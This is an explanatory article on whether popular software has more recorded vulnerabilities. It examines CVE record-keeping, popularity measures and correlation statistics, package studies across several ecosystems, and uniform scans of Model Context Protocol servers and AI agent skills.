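# Does the most widely used software have the most vulnerabilities, and does AI code auditing change that?

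## What is being counted when people say popular software has more vulnerabilities?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to do something the program should not allow, such as reading another person's files or taking over the machine. Since 1999, a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) has given known vulnerabilities numbered entries, called CVE records, so that vendors, researchers and defenders can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The catalogue added 48,150 records in 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, by the security company VulnCheck's count, the total for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck names AI-assisted searching of code as the main cause of the increase.

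People often say that the most widely used software has the most vulnerabilities, and many treat the number of vulnerability records against a program as a measure of how unsafe it is. A familiar version of this view is that Windows drew more attacks than the Mac because more people used it. When the Flashback malware infected hundreds of thousands of Macs in 2012, Nicolas Christin of Carnegie Mellon University gave this explanation in Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack*. He argued that Macs had escaped mass attack only because too few people owned them to make attacking them worthwhile. In 2003, Macs made up less than 1.5% of the world's desktop computers and less than 3.5% of its laptops.

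"Popular software has more vulnerabilities" can mean that popular programs contain more flaws, that people have found and recorded more flaws in them, or that attackers target them more often. Christin's point was only about attacks. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, attributed attackers' choices to return on effort, because writing malware for a new system means learning new skills and buying new tools, and a market for such tools already existed for Windows. These explanations could hold even if Windows had no more flaws than the Mac's system, and Antti Tikkanen of the security firm F-Secure saw little difference between recent versions of the two. Flashback got in through Java, which ran on both. Oracle, Java's owner, issued a fix in January, but Apple wrote its own and didn't release it until April, and the malware did much of its damage in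 between.

Attacks do not rise in proportion to use, either. Fortune's *that old mac malware canard* (2011) cited Richard Wang of Sophos Labs, whose team saw one or two attacks a week on Macs and tens of thousands a day on Windows PCs. Even at 10,000 a day, Windows PCs would have faced 70,000 attacks a week, at least 35,000 for every attack on a Mac. Macs made up roughly 7% of the world's computers, so there were only about 13 other computers for each Mac. Savage's economic argument could explain the gap, since attackers who choose only one system will choose the one with more users, and that system will then receive nearly all the attacks. Windows may also have been easier to break into. The attack figures do not show which explanation is right. They are also a poor guide to the number of recorded flaws, because VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of those flaws.

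### From flaw to CVE record

A flaw usually enters the code when a programmer makes a mistake. From then on it is a latent vulnerability, whether or not anyone has noticed it. It becomes a recorded vulnerability only after somebody finds it, reports it, gets it confirmed and obtains a public record for it. Some flaws drop out at each step, presumably the largest number at the first, because nobody is obliged to look for them.

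Some flaws are found but never reported, because an attacker keeps them secret or a maintainer fixes them without announcing it. Others are public, but only as ordinary bug reports. Simion, van der Horst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond CVEs*, searched for these in the public issue tracker of gRPC, an open-source framework that lets programs call one another over a network. They trained a small language model on old bug reports from the Chromium browser project and ran it on 9,906 gRPC issues, of which it flagged 232 as security-related. An expert who decides on CVE requests professionally reviewed all 232 and judged that 52 could plausibly qualify for a CVE number. None of the 52 was among the 11 gRPC records then listed in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which republishes and annotates CVE records. The project's maintainers had put their security label on only three of the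 52. The figure of 52 is uncertain because most of these issues were of moderate severity and only one expert judged them. It could also be too low, because the model missed some issues that did lead to CVE records.

Many reports made through proper channels are also missing from CVE counts. Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software*, collected 4,033 disclosed reports from two bug bounty platforms, which organise outsiders to hunt for flaws and in some cases pay them. Of these, 2,386 (59%) had no CVE number. Among 3,798 security advisories on GitHub (public notices of a vulnerability in a project), only 10% lacked one. Part of the difference arises because GitHub imports many of its advisories from the NVD, where every entry already has a number.

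Somebody also has to confirm that a candidate finding, meaning an unverified vulnerability, is real. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Ben Edwards of Empirical Security stressed that findings become records only after human review and coordination, so a jump in discovery does not translate directly into more catalogue records.

A CVE number comes from a CVE numbering authority (CNA), which is authorized to issue CVE records. Many CNAs are vendors or open-source projects that handle their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first chance to assign a number to the CNA closest to the product, often its maker. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have another CNA number it. If the flaw is not yet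 public and the maker denies that it is a vulnerability, the person who reported it has to open a dispute. If the maker is not a CNA, MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the CVE list, acts as a last resort and accepts a request from the discoverer when the maker will not ask or cannot be reached. A vendor with a trained security team can therefore get a record in a few steps, while the finder of a flaw in an abandoned hobby project may have to do all the work alone.

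CNAs also decide how many records a set of problems gets, based on whether developers could fix each problem independently. If a memory error occurs only after an arithmetic error, the two count as one vulnerability. A CNA that cannot tell whether two problems are independent should assign one number. Products that contain the same vulnerable code share one number, and a product that merely updates a flawed library gets no new one. A program built largely from other people's libraries can therefore have few records under its own name even though it contains every flaw in those libraries. Deliberately malicious code falls outside the definition. CNAs should not number flaws in software that was never publicly available, so a bank's in-house system will normally have no records, however many flaws it has.

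Records then pass to the NVD, where staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may enrich them. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, enrichment can add a severity score, a category of weakness and a machine-readable statement of the products and versions affected. Without that statement, a record is hard to match to a program automatically, which makes it harder to count flaws per product. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every record and gave priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, software that the federal government uses and software it classes as critical (NIST, 2026). A few records never reach the NVD. Ayala and colleagues found 47 numbered vulnerabilities missing from it, and MITRE had 12 of them added as soon as it was told.

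Even for one well-documented program, the number of vulnerabilities counted depends on the data source. Massacci and Nguyen, in *Which is the Right Source for Vulnerability Studies?*, counted 253 security bugs in Firefox 2.0 using Mozilla's public advisories and bug tracker. They then traced each fix back through the source code's history to the revision that had introduced the bug, worked out which releases had contained it, and counted 423. Mozilla's notices named the version in which a bug was fixed, and its developers had stopped checking version 2.0 for newly found bugs once they retired it. The trend also differed by source, with the count falling by a quarter from version 2.0 to 3.0 in the public sources and by about half in the reconstructed data.

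### The identity behind a vulnerability count

The losses along this path fit into one line of arithmetic:

**recorded = latent × share found × share recorded**

Here "latent" is the number of vulnerabilities in the code at any time during the period in question, "share found" is the fraction of those that somebody has discovered, and "share recorded" is the fraction of discovered vulnerabilities that have a public record. The equation is true by definition, and we can use it to ask which term has changed.

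Suppose program A is popular and has 50 latent flaws. Researchers have found 40% of them (20), and 90% of those (18) have records. Program B is obscure and has 200 latent flaws. People have found 2% of them (4), and half of those (2) have records. A has a quarter as many flaws as B but nine times as many records, because the share of flaws found is 20 times higher and the share of found flaws with records is 1.8 times higher (1/4 × 20 × 1.8 = 9). If developers have fixed every flaw anyone found and added no new ones, A still has 30 unknown flaws and B has 196.

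Only the left-hand side of the identity is easy to observe. The gRPC study gives a rough idea of the last factor, the share of known flaws that have records. It has 11 recorded flaws and 52 unrecorded candidates, so 17% of the 63 had records. In the bug bounty sample the figure was 41%. These are not estimates for software in general, but they show that the share varies a good deal. The latent total is the hardest term to measure because it includes flaws nobody has found.

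### Measuring popularity

Popularity is no easier to measure than vulnerability. Studies use whatever figure is available for the software they examine, and each figure leaves something out.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Installs | Copies present on machines | Copies inside other products; software that sends no usage data to its maker |
| Downloads | Requests to a server for the program or package | The difference between a new user and an automated system fetching the same package all day |
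| Dependents | Other projects or packages that build on it | Finished applications, which people use but other programs do not import |
| Market share | Its portion of sales or use within a category | The size of the category, and differences between regions |
| GitHub stars | Accounts that have bookmarked the project | Users who never visit GitHub; people who starred it and moved on |

The choice of popularity measure can move a program a long way up or down a ranking. In 2011, Apple had more than 10% of the PC market in the United States but roughly 7% worldwide. The largest counts that Ayala and colleagues report for the open-source repositories in their data are 25.5 million dependent projects and 90,823 dependent packages. The first is about 280 times the second, mainly because any repository can be a project, while a package is something its author has published for others to use.

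Stars measure interest among developers, who are also the people most likely to read the code and notice flaws. A link between stars and CVE records may therefore be due more to the number of people who read the code than to the number who use the software.

### Counts, densities and correlations

Large programs have more places for mistakes, and many popular programs are large. Researchers often correct for this with vulnerability density, the number of vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code. An operating system with 300 recorded flaws in 30 million lines has a density of 0.01. A small library with 20 recorded flaws in 20,000 lines has a density of 1, a hundred times higher, although its raw count is far lower. The raw count is closer to what a security team has to patch, while density is a fairer way to compare how carefully people wrote the code. Density does not correct for how thoroughly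 people have searched for flaws. Nearly every study calculates it from recorded flaws, so a program that nobody examines will have a low density even if it has many flaws.

To test whether popularity and vulnerability counts go together across many programs, researchers compute a correlation coefficient. This is a number between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means that programs with more of one thing tend to have more of the other, a value near −1 means that more of one goes with less of the other, and 0 means that there is no such tendency. Take five invented programs:

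| Program | Downloads a month | CVE records |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 | 0 |
| Q | 2,000 | 1 |
| R | 3,000 | 3 |
| S | 4,000 | 2 |
| T | 100,000 | 4 |

The ordinary (Pearson) coefficient uses each program's distance above or below the average in each column. It is the sum of the products of each program's two distances, divided by a measure of the overall spread of both columns, which keeps it between −1 and 1. Here it is 0.72.

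A rank correlation, usually Spearman's, compares only the order of the values, not their sizes. The programs rank P, Q, R, S, T by downloads and P, Q, S, R, T by records, so only R and S differ, each by one position. Spearman's formula is 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of programs and D is the sum of the squared differences in position. With n = 5 and D = 2, the correlation is 0.9.

If T had 40 records instead of 4, the ordinary coefficient would rise to 0.999, almost entirely because of that one program. The rank correlation would stay at 0.9 because the order would not change. In practice, a few packages have far more downloads than the rest, so rank correlation is usually the safer measure here.

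Neither coefficient explains why two quantities are correlated or measures the size of the effect. A rank correlation of 0.9 is possible whether popular programs have one more record than obscure ones or a thousand more. If every heavily downloaded program resembled program A above and every rarely downloaded one resembled program B, downloads and CVE records would have a strong positive correlation, even though the popular programs would contain a quarter as many flaws as the others.

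## Do widely used packages have more recorded vulnerabilities?

Packages with recorded vulnerabilities tend to be more popular than packages without them. *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security* (Ruohonen and Ramadan, 2025), the largest study of the question, covers 381,993 packages for PHP, a programming language used by many websites. These are nearly all the packages on Packagist, the main public repository for PHP software. Packagist lists the vulnerabilities reported for each package, many of them with CVE numbers. In December 2024 it listed at least one for only 777 packages, or 0.2%. Of these, 433 had one vulnerability and 93 had nine or more.

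Ruohonen and Ramadan also collected six measures of each package's popularity: installs, dependents, GitHub stars, watchers (accounts that ask to hear about changes), forks (copies that developers make to work on the code themselves) and "suggesters" (other packages that recommend it as an optional extra). The 777 affected packages had a higher average than the rest on all six. The averages were of logarithms, so a few giant packages could not have produced the result by themselves. Ruohonen and Ramadan had set out to replicate work on Java packages by Siavvas and colleagues, who concluded in 2018 that popularity was not a reliable indicator of security. They reported that this conclusion did not hold for the packages they studied.

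A newer study of Java agrees with the PHP result. Yang-Smith and Abdellatif (2025), in *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven*, began with 3,362 CVE records for packages in Maven, the main repository for Java software. They had full GitHub activity data for only 175 repositories, which accounted for 456 of the records. The rank-biserial correlation between having a CVE record and the number of stars was 0.474. Across all pairs of one project with a CVE record and one without, this is the share in which the affected project has more stars, minus the share in which it has fewer. The affected project therefore has more stars in about 74% of pairs, leaving ties aside.

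All 17 measures in the Maven study had positive correlations with recorded vulnerabilities, and stars ranked tenth. The number of comments on a project's issue tracker had the highest correlation, at 0.679, which means the two rankings agreed on about 84% of pairs. The "contributor absence factor", the smallest number of people who do half of a project's work, had a correlation of 0.660, and the number of participants had 0.651. Among the measures closest to popularity, forks (0.629) had a higher correlation than stars. How busy a project is therefore seems to matter at least as much as how many people like it.

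The Maven figures are less reliable than they appear. Yang-Smith and Abdellatif compared 456 cases with a CVE record to 10,675 without one, and warned that this imbalance could make the comparison unreliable. The cases also far outnumber the 175 repositories, which suggests that each project appears many times, at different dates. If so, the cases are not independent, and a project's later entries would have more stars because stars accumulate over time.

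### How fast do records rise with use?

The PHP and Maven comparisons only separate packages that have records from packages that don't, so they don't show whether the number of records keeps growing as use grows. Ruohonen (2019) examined this in *A Demand-Side Viewpoint to Software Vulnerabilities in WordPress Plugins*, which covers add-ons for WordPress, the program that then ran perhaps a third of all websites. In November 2018, when more than 55,000 plugins were available, the WPScan vulnerability database listed 2,629 vulnerabilities in 1,657 plugins. About 26% of the listed plugins had more than one vulnerability.

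Ruohonen fitted a statistical model to the 1,498 plugins with complete data to estimate how installs changed the chance of having several vulnerabilities. The model held fixed the time since the last update, the number of five-star reviews, whether the author had written only one plugin, and whether WordPress's plugin directory had withdrawn the plugin. The table compares each group with plugins that have fewer than 100 installs.

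| Installs | Added probability of having several vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| 100 to 999 | 0.117 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 0.205 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 0.313 |
| 100,000 or more | 0.445 |

The probability of having several recorded vulnerabilities rises with each step up in usage group. A companion model of the number of vulnerabilities gives a coefficient of 0.849 for the top group, or about 2.3 times as many as in the bottom group. Use differs by a factor of at least a thousand between those groups, so recorded vulnerabilities grow far more slowly than installs.

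However, the sample included only plugins with at least one recorded vulnerability. Tens of thousands of plugins had none on record, and many of those were presumably obscure, so including them would probably have widened the gap. The choice of database also mattered, because only about 28% of the listed vulnerabilities had a CVE number that led to an NVD entry. A study restricted to CVE records would have missed most of them.

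Most of this model's predictive power came from the number of installs. Given one plugin with several vulnerabilities and one with a single vulnerability, the model identified the one with several about 69% of the time from installs alone, compared with 50% for random guessing. Adding all the other information raised this to 71%.

The fullest evidence on how defect reports grow with use comes from Debian, a free operating system assembled from thousands of separately written programs. *Impact of Installation Counts on Perceived Quality*, by Herraiz, Shihab and colleagues, compares installs with defect reports for more than 13,000 packages in Debian's stable release, using data from August 2010. The install figures came from users who had agreed to send Debian a list of their installed packages. The study counts defects of every kind, most of them unrelated to security, so it bears on vulnerabilities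 only if people find security flaws in roughly the same way as other bugs.

Herraiz and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.45 between installs and defect reports. They then sorted the packages by installs and divided them into five equal groups.

| Group by installs | Mean defect reports | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| Second fifth | 11 | 6 | 21 |
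| Middle fifth | 17 | 8 | 33 |
| Fourth fifth | 32 | 12 | 60 |
| Highest fifth | 126 | 31 | 300 |

The typical package in the highest group had ten times as many reports as the typical package in the lowest. Popular packages also varied more, with some having thousands of reports and others a handful, while unpopular packages nearly always had few. Herraiz and colleagues described popularity as a limit on the number of reported defects, because a program with few users has few people to run into its bugs, however many there are. A popular program can reach a high count, but only if it has many bugs.

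"Limit" may be too strong a word. Counts of almost anything vary more as their average rises, so the same pattern would appear if reports grew with the number of users and varied a good deal from package to package. The limit was also not strict, because a standard deviation of 14 around a mean of 7 implies that some packages in the lowest group had dozens of reports. Still, a low count is not a good sign of quality in a little-used package, because we should expect low counts there from good and bad code alike.

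Herraiz and colleagues tested whether the pattern held in several subsets of the data. They excluded packages that Debian installs by default, because users don't choose those. They looked separately at libraries, games, editors and other types, and then only at reports from Debian's own developers, who can presumably recognize a real bug. In each case the most popular fifth of packages still had more defects than the others, although the differences among the less popular groups often vanished.

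### How much of the difference does popularity explain?

A real difference between two groups can still be a poor way of telling their members apart, as the PHP data suggest. Ruohonen and Ramadan used a regression, which fits a formula that predicts one quantity from several others, to predict each package's number of vulnerabilities from the six popularity measures and the number of releases. Together, these seven measures explained about 4.5% of the variation between packages, leaving the rest to other causes or chance. The figure is low partly because 99.8% of the packages have no vulnerabilities, and no straight-line formula predicts such data well. Ruohonen and Ramadan thought it was not bad in the circumstances.

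The regression also gave installs a negative coefficient, although the affected packages had more installs on average. The two results are compatible because the regression compares packages with equal stars, watchers, forks, dependents, suggesters and releases. Among such packages, the ones with more installs had slightly fewer recorded vulnerabilities. Popular packages usually score high on several of these measures at once, which makes the effect of each one hard to separate, and Ruohonen and Ramadan attribute the negative sign to this overlap. It might also reflect small libraries that other software installs automatically and that few developers ever look at or star. The regression results fit either explanation.

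Ruohonen and Ramadan then tried to sort packages into affected and unaffected ones. A program that called every package unaffected would be right 99.8% of the time but catch no affected packages, so they scored their results by balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of affected packages that the program catches and the share of unaffected packages that it clears. Guessing scores 0.5. They also evened out the training data, for example by repeating the few affected packages or discarding most of the unaffected ones. They compared three sets of inputs: the number of releases alone, releases plus a single averaged popularity score, and all seven measures separately. The table gives each method's best balanced accuracy across four ways of evening out the data.

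| Method | Releases only | Releases and average popularity | All seven measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.771 | 0.736 | 0.820 |
| Boosted logistic regression | 0.793 | 0.759 | 0.840 |
| Random forest | 0.704 | 0.696 | 0.825 |

Ruohonen and Ramadan took the better result from all seven measures as confirmation that popularity matters. But the number of releases, which is not a measure of popularity, scored 0.793 alone, against 0.840 for all seven. Adding one overall popularity score made the best result slightly worse with every method. The results improved only when the programs could weigh the six popularity measures separately. Because some of those measures had positive signs and others negative, it is hard to call the improvement an effect of popularity in general.

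A balanced accuracy of 0.840 is also less useful than it sounds. If the program correctly classified 84% of both affected and unaffected packages, it would flag about 650 of the 777 affected packages on Packagist and about 61,000 others. Only about one flagged package in a hundred would have a recorded vulnerability, though some of the others may have flaws that nobody has reported.

The number of releases is hard to interpret as a predictor of vulnerabilities because it is partly a result of them. A package may have many releases because it is old, actively developed or in need of repairs, and vulnerabilities are usually fixed in a new release. Ruohonen and Ramadan suggest that more releases may also lead to more installs.

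### Size, age and other complications

Code size could account for some of the link between popularity and recorded vulnerabilities, because popular programs are often large. Suppose every program has one recorded flaw per 10,000 lines, regardless of its popularity. If popular programs average 200,000 lines and unpopular ones 10,000, the popular ones will average 20 recorded flaws and the unpopular ones will average one. Popularity would then correlate strongly with recorded flaws, even though it had no influence on the flaws or the search for them.

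None of the PHP, Maven, WordPress and Debian studies controlled for code size. Yang-Smith and Abdellatif named project size as a possible cause of their result, since larger projects attract more issues of every kind. Herraiz and colleagues acknowledged that the most installed programs might also be the most complex. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, and the obvious way to fill it is to compare programs of similar size.

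*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) is a census of servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI applications connect to outside tools. It counts security findings in the servers' code rather than published vulnerabilities. With code size and age held fixed, more popular servers had fewer serious findings. Each increase of about 2.7-fold in stars went with 22% lower odds of a high-severity finding (the chance of having one divided by the chance of having none), while the same increase in the number of files went with 94% higher odds. On these figures, a server with 1,000 stars has about a fifth of the odds of an equally large and old server with no stars. But popular servers were also larger, and having about 13 times as many files would cancel that advantage.

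Whether to control for program size depends on the question. Popular projects attract contributors, who add features, which add code. If use makes a program grow and the growth brings flaws, controlling for size leaves out part of popularity's effect on vulnerabilities. Someone deciding how much patching to expect from a popular program needs the total effect, including size, while controlling for size helps someone who wants to know whether popular code is worse code.

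Age could also produce the correlation, since older software has had longer to collect both users and records. This seems to have mattered little in Debian, where the rank correlation was only 0.16 between a package's age and its recent use, and −0.01 between its age and the number of defects fixed in 2010. When Herraiz and colleagues removed old packages' head start by counting only installs in use during the previous 30 days and defects fixed that year, the correlation between popularity and defects fell from 0.45 to 0.34. In the census of Model Context Protocol servers, age had a stronger simple correlation with findings than stars or recent maintenance did, but the correlation was only 0.087. Age should matter more for lifetime totals, such as those in the PHP study, than for the number of flaws found in a year.

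Vulnerabilities may also change popularity. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025) compares different versions of the same Java package. On a one-year measure of popularity, versions without a given vulnerability scored about 340 points higher on average than versions with it. Users may have moved to the fixed version, or the most used version may have been the newest, which included the fix. Studies that compare current popularity with all past vulnerabilities, as the PHP study does, will understate the link if users sometimes abandon an affected package altogether.

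Automatically generated packages distort some popularity figures. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics* (2025) identified 71,710 of them on npm, the main repository for JavaScript, which is about 2% of the packages listed. A manual check of 100 found no mistakes. Many of these packages depend on one another, which inflates their number of dependents, and they made up 532 of the 1,000 npm packages with the most direct dependents. Using that list to test whether popular packages have more vulnerabilities would probably understate the link, because most of the list is spam that nobody audits and few people knowingly use.

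### Is the most used software also the most recorded?

The package studies measure general tendencies, but the popular claim is often that the most widely used software has the most vulnerabilities. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco ranked products by their CVE records for 2025, and The Stack published the top five. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, came first, followed by Windows 10, Android, Adobe Experience Manager and Apple's macOS. The kernel had 5,803 records that year, about 12% of all the records published, according to Mondoo's *State of Vulnerabilities 2026*. Four of the five run on enormous numbers of machines, but Adobe Experience Manager, which large organisations buy to run their websites, had more records than macOS.

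The list for the first half of 2026 fits the claim less well. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer who posts as gregkh (2026), counted the records by product. The table omits 888 records with no product name.

| Product | CVE records, January to June 2026 | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 2,309 | Operating system kernel |
| Chrome | 1,584 | Web browser |
| OpenClaw | 497 | New open-source AI agent |
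| Windows 10 Version 1607 | 284 | One release of Windows, from 2016 |
| Firefox | 255 | Web browser |
| Android | 153 | Phone operating system |
| AVideo | 141 | Open-source program for running a video site |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 | 136 | Linux system for businesses |
| iOS and iPadOS | 124 | Phone and tablet operating systems |

Chrome and Linux are among the most used programs in the world, and they had by far the most recorded vulnerabilities. Below them, the ranking has little to do with how widely software is used. AVideo had more recorded vulnerabilities than iOS, and Firefox had more than Android, although far more people use Android. OpenClaw, a new program, had more than Firefox and Android combined.

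Differences in reporting account for some of this. Kroah-Hartman argued that commercial vendors such as Apple and Microsoft request CVE numbers only for flaws they judge serious, while open-source projects have to report everything because they can't know how people will use their code. He has an interest in this argument, since his own project tops the list. But the kernel team gives CVE numbers to thousands of ordinary bug fixes, which accounts for much of its total. Kroah-Hartman also praised OpenClaw for documenting its flaws thoroughly. A high rank can therefore reflect openness as well as a large number of flaws.

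The ranking also depends on what counts as one product. Microsoft's records name individual releases of Windows, so the table lists a single release from 2016 rather than Windows as a whole. WordPress is missing because each record for a plugin names the plugin's own developer. Patchstack, a security company that specialises in WordPress plugins, assigned 7,007 CVE numbers in 2025, more than the Linux kernel's total. WordPress would probably have ranked first if its plugins had counted as part of it. CVELogic's lifetime totals are similarly distorted, with 5,351 records for Fedora, a Linux system, and 2,974 for Windows 10. Fedora has a small fraction of Windows 10's users, but its total includes flaws in the thousands of other people's programs that it bundles.

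The half-year ranking is already out of date because it covers about a third of 2026's records so far. According to the monthly totals in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, the catalogue gained 34,903 records from January to June and 71,154 from July to November.

A stricter test is to choose software by how widely it is used and then look up its vulnerability records. SQLite is a small database engine built into other programs. Its developers estimate on the SQLite website that billions of copies exist, since every smartphone has it, and that it is probably the second most widely deployed software library, after the data-compression library zlib. They have a stake in the ranking and admit that exact figures are impossible. Daniel Stenberg, who wrote a rival candidate, the data-transfer tool curl, called their list of contenders "pretty good" in *The most used software components in the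 world*.

By July 2026, zlib had 17 CVE records going back to 2002, and SQLite had 66 going back to 2009, according to Radical Notion's *zlib Vulnerabilities* and *sqlite Vulnerabilities*. CVELogic's lifetime total for the Linux kernel is 13,472, about 200 times SQLite's and nearly 800 times zlib's. The kernel is also on billions of devices, because Android is built on it, so a difference in use can't explain a gap that large. Age doesn't explain it either, since OpenClaw collected over seven times as many records in six months as SQLite had in 17 years.

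Code size explains much of the difference in recorded vulnerabilities between the kernel and SQLite. The kernel has around 40 million lines and SQLite around 156,000. Dividing the lifetime totals by these rough figures gives about 0.34 records per thousand lines for the kernel and 0.42 for SQLite. SQLite therefore has, if anything, slightly more records for its size, despite having about 200 times fewer in total. The calculation is crude, because it divides a whole history of records by the present size of the code, and the two line counts treat comments differently. It still suggests that SQLite's low count is due more to its small size than to exceptionally clean code.

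SQLite's developers also say that their library's flaws rarely matter in practice because an attacker usually needs to run their own database commands or supply a doctored database file, and most applications that contain SQLite allow neither. Libraries that decode images or handle encrypted traffic lack this protection because they take input directly from strangers. According to the *SQLite Slaps* post on avi.im, SQLite has over 600 lines of test code for every line of the program, and its three maintainers don't accept outside contributions. Heavy testing could well have kept flaws out, although the density figure doesn't show this.

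The 66 records are a poor count of SQLite's flaws. Its developers don't request CVE numbers, so every record comes from someone else, often weeks after a fix. In September 2025, the SQLite website listed 43 recent CVE records that mention the library, with the developers' comments. They marked ten as not bugs in SQLite, including two for flaws in a web calendar that uses it. They placed three more outside the core library and called two duplicates. They dispute that most of the remaining 28 are true vulnerabilities. The kernel's team, by contrast, assigns CVE numbers to its own flaws and does so generously.

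SQLite and zlib are among the most widely used software but don't have the most records. They still fit the weaker tendency for widely used packages to have more recorded vulnerabilities than others. Among the PHP packages, 99.8% had no recorded vulnerability and only 93 of 381,993 had nine or more, so even zlib's 17 records would put it in the top 0.03%.

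## Does the link survive when every program gets the same check?

A program may have many recorded vulnerabilities because it has many flaws or because many people have looked for them. A researcher can tell which by running the same test in the same way on every program in a collection and counting what it finds, since the count doesn't depend on how much attention each program received before.

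In the identity recorded = latent × share found × share recorded, a uniform check replaces the last two terms with a single detection rate that is roughly the same for every program. In the earlier example, a scanner that catches 30% of the flaws in any program would find 15 of the 50 in the popular program A and 60 of the 200 in the obscure program B. It would miss most of the flaws in both but correctly show that B has four times as many, whereas the recorded counts made A look worse.

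Ruohonen and Ramadan made a similar point about their own PHP results. They argued that audits and scans come closer to "real" security than counts of reported vulnerabilities do, and they doubted that the 381,216 packages without a report were free of flaws.

The method works only if the scanner catches about the same share of flaws in popular programs as in obscure ones and raises false alarms about as often in both. No scanner meets these conditions exactly.

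### A census of 14,353 servers

The most complete test of popularity by this method is Obada Kraishan's census of Model Context Protocol servers in *Same Name, Different Server*. Kraishan, of Texas Tech University, copied the whole public registry of 21,643 servers in August 2026 and was able to fetch and scan source code for 14,353 of them. The scanner searches for 31 text patterns that suggest one of eight kinds of flaw, such as a server that accepts requests from anyone on the network. It flagged 2,183 servers (15.2%), including 1,599 (11.1% of those scanned) with at least one high-severity finding.

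The rank correlation between a server's GitHub stars and its number of findings was 0.008. With this many servers, the margin of error is about 0.016 either way, so the census rules out all but a tiny correlation.

Kraishan also sorted the servers by stars into ten equal groups, or deciles. The share with a high-severity finding fell from 18.6% in the second-lowest decile, rose again in the eighth and ninth, and then dropped to 7.5% in the highest. Kraishan suggested that servers in the second-lowest decile might be visible enough for people to install but not for anyone to review.

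That explanation doesn't fit the data. Of the 14,353 servers, 7,156 had no stars, so every server in the lowest four deciles must have had none, and the first and second deciles were equally popular by this measure. Something else, perhaps their order in the registry, must have decided which decile each of these servers went into, so the peak of 18.6% isn't evidence about popularity. The low rate in the top decile is better evidence, because those servers did have more stars than the others, but 7.5% against 11.1% for all servers is a modest advantage.

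In the regression described earlier, which held size and age fixed, popular servers had a clearer advantage. The odds ratio for having findings was 0.78 for each 2.7-fold increase in stars, compared with 1.94 for the same increase in files. Older servers were also more likely to have findings, with an odds ratio of 1.38. Popular servers tend to be larger, which roughly cancels their advantage and probably explains why the plain correlation was so close to zero. Neither recent maintenance nor a declared licence made a clear difference. Together, all six variables explained little about which servers had findings. The model's pseudo-R² was 0.05, where 0 roughly means no better than guessing from the overall rate.

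The check didn't cover the same share of every server's code. To keep the work manageable, Kraishan fetched at most 40 files from each repository, starting with the ones most likely to handle outside requests. The check therefore covered at most a tenth of a server with 400 files, but could cover all of a server with ten. Since popular servers tend to be larger, this probably makes them appear to have fewer vulnerabilities than they do. The size measure in the regression seems to count only the fetched files, in which case it can't correct for this.

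Many of the findings were also false alarms. Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand, 42 from each of the seven kinds of flaw the scanner found, and judged 165 to be real. That is a precision (the share of findings that are real) of 0.56. The table shows how precision varied by kind of flaw, and its last column multiplies that precision by the share of servers flagged.

| Kind of flaw | Servers flagged | Precision | Corrected share |
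|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without a login | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Relies on other packages without fixing their versions | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Fetches any web address it is given | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Lets outsiders run commands | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Has broader permissions than it needs | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Handles passwords or keys carelessly | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
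| Passes a user's credentials to another service | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |

After this correction, the share of servers with a high-severity flaw falls from 11.1% to about 7.6%. Kraishan did not correct the popularity results in the same way. If the false alarms are unrelated to popularity, they weaken any real correlation, but even a correlation several times larger than 0.008 would be negligible. It would be a bigger problem if the rate of false alarms differed between popular and obscure servers. The sample doesn't show whether it did, because Kraishan chose it by kind of flaw. One person did all the labelling.

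The census's biggest limit is that it covers new and mostly obscure programs. The registry's earliest entry dated from September 2025, eleven months before the snapshot, and the median server had one star. Few of these programs have had time to attract many users, and those users have had little time to report flaws or send fixes. The census shows that stars are almost unrelated to safety among such programs, but it can't show how software used by billions of people compares with software used by a thousand.

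### Popular agent skills can do more

A uniform check of another kind of AI add-on did find a link with popularity. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent loads and follows. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. An AI model read every file in each skill, and an agent then ran all but three in an isolated environment. Pandey and colleagues gave each skill one score for malicious intent and another for exposure, meaning how much damage the skill's capabilities could lead to.

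| Marketplace and measure of popularity | Result | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skillsmp, by stars | Notable exposure | 35.5% | 38.0% | 42.6% |
| skillsmp, by stars | Signs of malice | 5.8% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| ClawHub, by downloads | Notable exposure | 62.4% | 68.5% | 69.6% |
| ClawHub, by downloads | Signs of malice | 4.6% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

Exposure rose with popularity on both marketplaces, by about seven percentage points from the lowest band to the highest. Malice had no consistent relationship with popularity. Pandey and colleagues attributed the rise in exposure to more widely adopted skills doing more. This resembles the census, in which popular servers were larger and larger servers had more findings. Exposure differs from vulnerability, however, because a skill that needs to read files and run commands can score high without containing a mistake.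 Pandey and colleagues also left out the most popular skills and the ones nobody used, so their bands cover only the middle of the range.

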